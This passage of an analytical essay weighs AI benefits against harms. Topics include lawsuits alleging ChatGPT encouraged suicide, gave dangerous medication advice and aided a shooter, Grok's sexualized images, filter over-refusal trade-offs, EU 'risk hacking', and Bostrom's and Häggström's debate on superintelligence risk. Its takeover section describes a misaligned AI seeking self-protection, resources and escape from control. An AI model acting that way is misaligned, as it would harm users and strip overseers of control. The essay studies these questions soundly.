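Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. The states also object to the collection of children's data and to design that they say encourages dependence. With Florida's suit, similar claims are now before courts in nine states. If the states are right about the safety claims, users did not know what risk they were taking, which matters for any argument that relies on their consent.

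### How many deaths caused or prevented?

To find ChatGPT's effect on suicide, researchers would need to compare users' actual suicide rate with the rate the same people would have had without it. The net number of deaths caused is

*N* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀),

where *N* is the number of users, *r*₁ their yearly suicide rate and *r*₀ the rate they would otherwise have had. A negative result means that the chatbot prevents more deaths than it causes. Altman's 1,500 a week is an estimate of *N* × *r*₁, and the nine deaths are at most a small part of it. Nobody in these exchanges offered a value for *r*₀.

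The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on them. If ChatGPT raised or lowered their risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent 720 deaths a year. Either effect would be far larger than the published count of nine, but neither would be visible in national statistics.

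A randomized trial could in principle measure how chatbots affect the suicide rate, but it would need about 17 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change over a year. Existing trials are far smaller. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, assigned 210 adults to a chatbot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, the chatbot group had clearly improved more. But the researchers had designed the chatbot for treatment, and staff watched for signs of danger. At the worldwide rate, about 0.001 suicides would be expected among 210 people in four weeks, so the trial could show a benefit for symptoms but could not measure an effect on deaths.

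In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier at the end. Because participants chose how much to use it, their loneliness may have led to the heavier use. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the results don't show how they would have fared without it.

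Ordinary cohort studies, which follow users and non-users over time, have the same problem. The rofecoxib study partly avoided it by comparing users of two similar painkillers. Comparing users of two chatbots would likewise be more reliable than comparing users with non-users, though it would show only which chatbot was safer.

OpenAI could run a much larger experiment than any university by introducing a new safeguard to a random half of 800 million users four weeks before the other half. At the worldwide suicide rate, about 2,800 people in each group would kill themselves in that time. Chance would usually make the two totals differ by fewer than 150, so the effect of a safeguard that prevented 10% of the deaths, or about 280, would be detectable. The company would need to match accounts with death records, which few governments would allow and many users would resent. A national health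 service could run a smaller experiment, with better protection for privacy, by counting hospital treatments for suicide attempts, which are more common than suicides.

Altman's condition for accepting a risk was that it be one "that we understand", and the effect on suicide does not meet that condition until someone does such a study.

### Do the benefits have better evidence?

Chatbots' benefits are even harder to count one by one, because a suicide that a chatbot prevents does not lead to a lawsuit. Lives saved may go unnoticed, as deaths from a delayed medicine do, and to judge chatbots fairly, assessors should not assume that the number of lives saved is either small or large.

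Some of the most impressive results are in medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presents a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

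This is strong evidence that the system is better at the task, but the number of lives it would save depends on what happens after a wrong diagnosis. Based on the emergency figures, the system would correctly diagnose 3,300 more of every 10,000 patients. If doctors would have corrected 90% of the errors in time anyway, and the right treatment would save 1 in 20 of the remaining patients, the system would save about 17 lives. If doctors would have corrected 99%, it would save about two. Real patients also forget things, describe symptoms badly and miss tests, so either the system or the physicians could do worse than in the simulation.

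In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied almost 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had help from a tool built on an OpenAI model and others did not. Those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' own reports of how they were doing did not differ significantly between the groups. DeSantis had suggested that hospitals and insurers adopt AI because they can make money from it, with "the patient getting lost in the shuffle". The lower error rates count against that as a general claim, though they would matter more if patients had also recovered faster.

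The systems in both studies were built for clinical use. A patient who asks a general chatbot for advice at home may have no clinician to catch a mistake. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents are suing, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. One alleged error does not cancel the results of a trial of 40,000 visits, but unsupervised advice could still be unsafe even when systems succeed in supervised clinics.

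Economists can also ask what users think the technology is worth. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American users would want to be paid about $98 on average to give up generative AI for a month, or roughly $97 billion a year for 82 million adult users. This measures benefit better than spending does, since many people use chatbots for free.

The figure is still an imperfect measure of social benefit. Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot would demand a lot to give it up, and the method counts this as a large benefit. A student may want $98 only because other students would keep their chatbots, and might ask for much less if everyone gave them up together. Users also have no reason to subtract the harm to people whom others deceive with AI. The estimate leaves out some benefits too, such as medical discoveries that will help people who never use a chatbot.

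### One product, unrelated uses

A painkiller has one main benefit, and its side effects come from taking it for that benefit. A general-purpose chatbot's benefits and harms can come from separate uses, such as writing computer code for one person, comforting another and drafting a fraudulent email for a third. Adding up the benefits and harms of every use can hide a use that does more harm than good.

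| Use | Benefit | Harm | Net benefit | Benefit-harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work and study | 900 | 5 | 895 | 180 |
| Health questions | 90 | 15 | 75 | 6 |
| Companionship for children | 10 | 30 | −20 | 0.33 |
| All uses | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 20 |

The whole product has a ratio of 20, but removing the companionship would raise its net benefit to $970 million. Under the separability test used for fertilizer and gas, the value of the computer code cannot justify the harm to the children if the company can offer the code without the companionship.

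Companies can rarely restrict one use of AI without affecting others. Checking ages to keep children out reduces adults' privacy, and filters make mistakes. Suppose that 100 of every million health conversations are dangerous, and that a filter would stop 80 of them but also refuse 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. The filter does more good than harm if preventing one dangerous conversation matters more than avoiding 125 mistaken refusals. That is very likely if the conversation might lead to a death. It is unlikely if a filter with the same error rates only prevents poor tax advice.

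Altman is therefore right that preventing every misuse would require giving up too much. But companies and governments can choose from many levels of restriction between accepting all the bad uses and shutting most people out. They can also choose a different level for each use, so even if AI does more good than harm overall, that does not determine how much to restrict any particular use.

### Control after release

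OpenAI can change ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people at once because it runs on the company's own computers. Carmakers in 1970 had no such way to make the cars they had already sold safer. Altman told Carlson that he lost sleep over "very small decisions" about how the model behaves because they affect so many people. He also said that he was the person to hold accountable.

In the October 2025 report, OpenAI judged that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Unsatisfactory answers fell from 23% to 9%, and users did not have to buy anything or change their habits. If the company keeps running an old version when a better one is ready, it is choosing to allow the additional unsatisfactory answers, though it may have a good reason, such as needing time to test for new faults.

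Some safeguards conflict with other things users value, such as privacy. Altman said OpenAI was considering whether to call the authorities when a child talks seriously about suicide and the company cannot reach the parents. Such calls might save some children but stop others from confiding in anyone. An experiment could measure both effects, but someone would still have to decide how much loss of privacy to accept to save a life.

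A company has less control over a model after releasing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. It can no longer withdraw the model or add a safeguard to every copy, so before releasing the weights it has to consider everything that people might later do with them.

The families and OpenAI also disagree in the San Francisco cases about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families call it a defective product, which would subject OpenAI to strict liability, so they would not have to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that it provides a service, to which strict liability does not apply. Whichever side is right about the law, calling ChatGPT a service does not weaken the moral case for continued care, because someone who provides a service every day has more opportunities to notice and prevent harm than someone who sells a product once.

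### Rights and balancing in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much as a cost-benefit analyst would. But it also counts interference with fundamental rights, such as dignity, data protection and freedom from discrimination, as harm. The law prohibits some uses of AI, allows others under strict requirements and leaves most of the rest alone.

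Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, describe two rounds of balancing. Lawmakers first weigh the possible harm to people's rights, health and safety against the AI system's purpose. They then weigh the risk a regulation would remove against the burden it would place on companies, public bodies and regulators.

Even the prohibitions involve balancing harm against benefit. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion on the worker may be just as great when the exception applies, so whether it is legal depends on its purpose. This is closer to the view that an important enough good can justify infringing a right than to the view that some infringements are wrong whatever they achieve.

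The law does not state how to combine probability and severity. Gasiola and colleagues think it implies a "severity-first" approach, which would give more attention to graver harms. This approach also fits the idea of fundamental rights better than multiplying probability by severity, which would make a serious violation count for almost nothing if it was rare enough.

Companies make some of these assessments themselves, so they can engage in what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", or choosing measurements that put a system in a lower risk category. Suppose a chatbot with 800 million users causes 800 deaths a year. The annual risk is one in a million per user. If each user has 500 conversations a year, the company could instead report a risk of one in 500 million per conversation, which is also correct but sounds much less worrying.

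Another prohibition covers AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of a person or group and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It might apply to a chatbot designed to make lonely teenagers dependent on it. But a regulator would have to show that such harm was likely, and that kind of evidence is missing for suicide.

General-purpose AI is hard to classify in a scheme that sorts systems largely by purpose. The EU therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, with additional duties for the makers of the most capable ones. This avoids assigning one risk category to everything a chatbot does, but regulators still have to consider particular uses.

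### Verdicts on chatbots

An aggregationist should probably approve of today's chatbots as a whole. American users seem to gain $97 billion a year from them, which would offset about 6,800 deaths at $14.2 million per statistical life. That is roughly one-seventh of all suicides in the United States, and no available evidence suggests an effect that large. Fraud, lost privacy and other harms would reduce the margin, and the $97 billion may be too high. But as with the device's guard, a large total benefit doesn't justify leaving out a cheap safeguard.

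Contractualists who compare risks in advance would ask how the risk is distributed. Most adults probably gain more from a chatbot than they lose from a very small risk of harm. A severely depressed user may face a much greater risk, and other users' convenience does not benefit that person. Frick's decomposition test is especially hard to pass here. The company may not know at sign-up who is in danger, but once a conversation contains explicit signs of suicidal planning, it can know, and it has to be able to justify its next step to that user. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15% still holds, more than a million people have such conversations every week, so the company cannot treat all its potential victims as statistical.

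A strict ex post contractualist would compare a user's death with the largest loss any one survivor would suffer without the chatbot. If the chatbot only saves people time, that comparison counts against it. If it also saves lives, as a good diagnosis might, the losses on both sides are comparable, and someone who breaks ties by counting lives would need the missing data on how many people it saves and how many die because of it.

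On a rights view, adults who understand the risks may take them, so the claim that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety matters a great deal. Children's consent counts for much less, and people who never use AI have not consented at all. In January 2026, users of Grok made sexualized images of real women and of some children, until xAI, the company behind it, restricted the feature. A woman in one of these images may never have used Grok, and her complaint does not depend on how many people it helped with their work. Hansson's fair exchange of risks does little to justify xAI's conduct, because although she may benefit from AI in other ways, none of those benefits required the company to let strangers make sexualized images of her. Someone who loses savings to an AI-written scam has a similar complaint, though the ability to write a convincing email is much harder to separate from its good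 uses.

The suicide cases differ in whether ChatGPT is said to have caused harm or allowed it. Altman described users whom ChatGPT failed to save, which sounds like allowing harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, claim that ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself. If that is true, it helped cause his death. OpenAI can therefore have a strong duty to stop ChatGPT from encouraging suicide and a weaker duty to make it as good as a crisis counselor. The weaker duty is still considerable, because the person in danger is already talking to ChatGPT and a better reply may take very little effort.

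When a user attacks someone else, the AI company at most enables the harm. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a widow's claim that ChatGPT helped plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University in which a gunman killed her husband. She argues that free speech does not protect OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply to a suit over the shooting, which is that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. How far the gunman's choice excuses OpenAI depends on what he typed, whether a reasonable safeguard would have recognized the danger, and whether the answers gave him anything he could not easily have found elsewhere.

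## A risk to everyone: advanced AI and catastrophe

Altman said that the world should accept some bad things for the sake of AI's benefits, but not catastrophic ones. The worst fears are that *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might kill everyone or take control of the world for good. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) writes that machines could become much better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, perhaps soon. Unless developers align such a system's goals with human values, he argues, it may end up with quite different ones, and almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to protect itself and acquire resources.

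Such a catastrophe would kill both users and bystanders. Whether any benefit could justify risking it depends partly on what would happen to those people if no one took that risk.

### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. The patient may die on the operating table, but will die fairly soon without the operation. Bostrom doesn't consider a world without superintelligence a safe baseline, because about 170,000 people die every day and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging.

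Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective, and leaves future generations for later work. His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If *L*₀ is the number of years people can expect to live without it and *L*₁ the number they can expect if it succeeds, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk that everyone dies is below

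1 − *L*₀ / *L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). For *L*₁ he supposes medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. This gives 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

The 40 years is probably a little low, because people who have reached 30 can expect to live past 73, but using 50 would still give a break-even risk of 96%. The result depends much more on the 1,400 years. Bostrom points out that if success added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 33%. The break-even risk also differs between people, as the table shows for his 1,400 years and for 100.

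| Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk if success brings 100 years | Break-even risk if success brings 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 96% |
| 40 | 60% | 97% |
| 8 | 92% | 99% |

The baseline could change too. If ordinary medical research were about to extend people's remaining lives to 700 years, the break-even risk for AI that could extend them to 1,400 years would fall to 50%. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against aging would be a reason to wait much longer.

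### Waiting for a safer operation

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. While the risk is above that level, another year of research adds more to people's life expectancy than another year of ordinary deaths takes away. If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives these results.

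| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Share of people now alive who die during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | None |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 20% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 9% |

A long wait makes sense only if research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, it is finished after a short wait.

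Bostrom then finds that discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait in the second row from 8.8 years to 15.3. Assuming that each extra year of life matters less than the one before also favors waiting, while giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system they could deploy, because they can then study that system, so he tends to favor reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years, with tests that can change the decision. But he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into military programs or turning into a permanent ban.

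Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström, in his reply *Full speed ahead!*, calls this a "motte-and-bailey tactic", in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The charge is partly fair, because although the paper's subtitle restricts the analysis to existing people, Bostrom says in his opening sentence, without qualification, that superintelligence is like surgery and unlike roulette.

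### Possible extinction and certain deaths

A harder objection starts from a footnote where Bostrom says that the risk in his model can stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of humanity that dies. As one online commenter pointed out, this means that under the model, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years is as acceptable as a 97% chance of extinction and a 3% chance that everyone lives that long. Life expectancy is 42 years in both cases, two more than without superintelligence. Hardly anyone would agree to the killings. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the 97% chance of extinction is worse, because the killings would leave about 250 million people who could have descendants.

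The objection also holds at less extreme figures. A launch at 32% risk, as in the second row of the table, has the same expected death toll as killing 2.6 billion people.

A defender of the model can reply that the two choices differ in ways the model leaves out. Deliberate killing would leave some people with nothing and others with centuries, whereas a launch would succeed or fail for everyone. Even if a fair lottery picked the victims, the killing would fail Frick's decomposition test, because once the victims were picked, it would clearly be against each one's interests. These are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but they mean that life expectancy alone cannot show that a launch is permissible.

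### Whose lives go into the total?

The net benefit of delaying superintelligence depends heavily on whether future generations count. About 170,000 people die each day, so a year's delay would lose about 62 million lives if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths. If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, the delay saves more lives than it loses only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.76 percentage points. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If each of them counts equally, cutting the risk by about 1 in 160 million is enough.

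A total of well-being could also include AI systems, if they turn out to have feelings. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks criticizes total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of well-being among all sentient beings. He thinks this view is common among people who shape AI at the leading companies. If AI systems could get far more happiness than humans from the same resources, under this theory it could be right to replace humans with them. Hendrycks fears that these employees would accept some risk of human extinction, though he does not claim they want it. For example, he worries that they would release an AI they trusted after the public had voted to keep humans in charge.

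There is little evidence that such views are widespread. It consists largely of personal connections to the effective altruism movement and one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. The criticism also does not apply to Bostrom's 2026 model, which counts a universe full of happy machines and no people as a complete failure. But it does show how much an aggregationist's conclusions depend on whose welfare counts. Aggregationists who count only living people may want to hurry, those who add future humans should be very cautious, and those who add machines might not mind if humanity disappeared.

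### When rejecting aggregation favors the present

People who distrust such totals can end up less careful about catastrophic risk, as Curran (2025) shows in *Longtermism and aggregation*. In her example, a philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives on average, so an aggregationist would fund it.

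A one-to-one comparison sets a patient who faces near-certain death against a citizen who would gain only a 1 in 2 million better chance of survival. Limited aggregation does not help the citizens if their claims are too weak to be relevant. Curran tests this by asking whether someone may refuse to save another person to avoid the smaller loss. A man who sees a child choking across a dangerous road should cross it despite a tiny risk of being run over, so she concludes that a tiny risk of death is not relevant when compared with near-certain death.

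Curran thinks that the version of the theory that looks at the harms people would actually suffer must also choose the ten patients over the research, as long as it discounts unlikely deaths. The research would save 50 people on average, which is more than ten, but there is no outcome in which exactly 50 people die. The catastrophe kills either all 100 million people or nobody, and there is only a 1 in 2 million chance that the research makes the difference. Arthur therefore could not tell the ten patients that he was letting them die because he expected to save 50 others. If this version did not discount unlikely deaths, it would have to ban a useful flight path because of a minute risk to one person on an island.

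Far-future people are in the same position as Arthur's citizens because almost nothing anyone does now can change their individual prospects by much. Curran leaves open whether to give up on helping the far future or give up the doubts about aggregation, but she suspects that no theory can satisfy both convictions. Francis would object to an earlier step in the argument, because he thinks a small risk of death is always relevant to a large one.

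This argument weakens the case for caution much less when the risk to living people is large. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and a safety rule halved it, each living person's chance of survival would rise by 5 percentage points, 100,000 times the gain to each citizen in Curran's example. Nobody is required to take a 5% risk of death to save a stranger, so these claims are relevant by her own test. People who compare individuals' claims may therefore have strong reasons to reduce the risk from AI, but mostly for the sake of people alive today.

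### The young and the old

If superintelligence would give everyone 1,400 years of life, launching it at a 10% risk of catastrophe would raise everyone's life expectancy, including a newborn's. An ex ante contractualist may then have to permit the launch, for the same reason they would permit the vaccine that had a small chance of killing each child.

If a successful launch gives everyone only 100 more years of life, people's interests conflict. At a 50% risk, everyone can expect 50 more years, so the launch takes 10 expected years from someone with 60 left and adds 42 for someone with 8 left. The older person's complaint against a ban is more than four times as strong as the younger person's complaint against the launch, so comparing individuals favors the launch. This would hold up to a risk of 66%, however few old people there were.

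Suppose nine people in ten have 60 years left and the rest have 8. The average is 54.8 years, so an aggregationist would accept a risk of up to 45%. Between 45% and 66%, the theory meant to protect individuals from the majority would expose nine-tenths of humanity to a gamble that lowers their life expectancy, for the sake of the other tenth. At a 50% risk, each person in the larger group would lose 10 expected years if the gamble were taken, and each person in the smaller group would lose 42 if it were not. Limited aggregation avoids this result if a loss of 10 years is relevant to a loss of 42, because nine losses of 10 years outweigh one of 42.

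Another response is that the old have already had most of a normal life, so a child who dies at ten has a stronger complaint than someone of 80 who misses a cure. Bostrom discusses a version of this, the "full cup" view, on which years beyond about 70 add little. He agrees it would justify much longer waits, but rejects it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show that their claims are as strong as a child's.

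### Who agreed to the operation?

The comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. A surgeon would not operate on a competent patient who refused, even if the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. He also doubts that most people, offered a life of 1,000 years, would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. This is a guess, but surveys could test it.

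Häggström explains in an earlier paper why he asks only for a majority. Giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban, but Hansson thinks a procedure without a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

A vote would be much better than a decision by a few executives, but it would not satisfy everyone who believes in rights against risk. If 60% of people agreed, the other 40%, about 3.3 billion people, would still face a danger they had refused and could not escape by moving. Children could not vote. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Developers could offer something beforehand, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits, but that would be worth nothing if the launch ended in extinction.

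People who could have lived longer would also have a complaint if the world voted no. Whether it is as strong depends on the difference between causing and allowing harm. Suppose a year of life lost because of a launch counts *k* times as much as a year gained by one. The highest acceptable risk is then

(*L*₁ − *L*₀) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀ + *kL*₀).

With 40 and 1,400 years, the limit is 97% if *k* is 1, 77% if *k* is 10, and 25% if *k* is 100. With 40 and 100 years, the limits are 60%, 13% and 1.5%. So even a strong distinction between causing and allowing harm permits a large risk of extinction if the gain is big enough. Ruling out such gambles altogether requires a right that no amount of extra life for others can outweigh, or some other absolute constraint.

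### A loss that ends the series

Benefit-harm ratios work tolerably well for cars because people who survive one year's traffic can enjoy the next year's driving and make it safer. Human extinction would leave no later benefits to set against the loss, and nobody to correct the mistake.

The record before a catastrophe may also be reassuring. Häggström discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the *Faust parameter*, the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. Häggström believes the current risk is in double digits, and he warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98*ⁿ*, which falls below one-half at the 35th. Yet the chance that the first 20 releases would all go well is about two in three. Anyone who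 calculated the ratio after those 20 releases would find many benefits and no deaths from extinction.

An analyst could use expected benefits and harms instead of past ones, but the result would then depend on a probability that nobody knows. The table divides the years people can expect to gain from a launch by the years they can expect to lose, using Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years.

| Risk that everyone dies | Expected years gained per year lost |
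|---|---|
| 1% | 3,366 |
| 10% | 306 |
| 50% | 34 |
| 90% | 3.8 |

Experts' views span this whole range. Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, regard disaster as almost certain. The ratio is also too easy to satisfy. Requiring ten years gained for every year lost would be a strict standard for a medicine, but a regulator who applied it to advanced AI would accept a 50 percent chance of human extinction.

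Judging a technology by net benefit also runs into the problem of unknown probabilities. A one-in-a-million risk of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström thinks deserves serious weight. But he does not treat the figure as decisive, because philosophers and economists still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

Extinction is permanent, which is a further reason to wait. A government that delays a launch for a year can still permit it afterwards, perhaps with better evidence, but no one can undo a launch that causes extinction. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since people the technology might have saved will die in the meantime. A temporary pause may also last indefinitely, though people could still reverse that decision later.

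### Precaution instead of cost-benefit analysis

The *precautionary principle* holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

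Opponents of such regulation reply that the benefits of AI are certain and the dangers speculative, so the rules would cost more than they are worth. Druzin and colleagues answer that treaties on precaution usually call for measures to be cost-effective, not to pass a cost-benefit test. Suppose two rules would reduce the risk of extinction equally, one for $2 billion and the other for $5 billion. Regulators can choose the cheaper rule without putting a monetary value on humanity. But someone still has to decide how much safety to require, and the principle gives little guidance on that.

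Critics of precaution often cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has argued that precaution can block useful technologies. But as Druzin and colleagues point out, Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. For these, he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" and thinks "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense".

Druzin and colleagues' boldest proposal is to keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harms, including any threat to human existence. Developers know the most about their own systems, so making them provide the evidence is reasonable. But nobody fully understands today's models, and taken literally this standard would ban useful chatbots along with dangerous systems. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that shifting the burden of proof to developers does not yet have enough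 international support. The legal status of the precautionary principle is also disputed. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, but extending that duty to AI would be a large step.

Precaution is also harder to apply when doing nothing is dangerous. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could protect humanity from engineered diseases and other threats, so banning it might reduce the risk of extinction from AI but increase the risk from those threats. This is a reason to compare the two risks rather than ignore the one from AI.

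### Control as a limit

In November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They want AI companies to agree on how far such systems may surpass people and to have safeguards in place before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

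Taken at face value, this is a constraint rather than a weighing of benefits against harms. It rules out some ways of building superintelligence no matter how many diseases the system would cure. It also protects human control, which Bostrom's simple model leaves out. If machines ran the world and kept everyone alive for 1,400 years, the outcome would be a complete success under that model, but Altman and Brockman would have to count it as a failure. They warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding.

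The constraint is incomplete unless it specifies an acceptable probability of losing control. No developer can be certain of controlling a system much more capable than its makers, so a company that required certainty would never build one. A company that accepted a 1% chance of losing control would have a Faust parameter after all, and would need to explain who had agreed to that risk and whether it covered one system or every future system. Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as safety techniques improve, so it is especially important to specify which systems the risk covers.

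OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". This is compatible with the constraint as long as the company can keep control of what it builds. If it cannot, the constraint requires it to stop, even when a rival is ready to build the same system.
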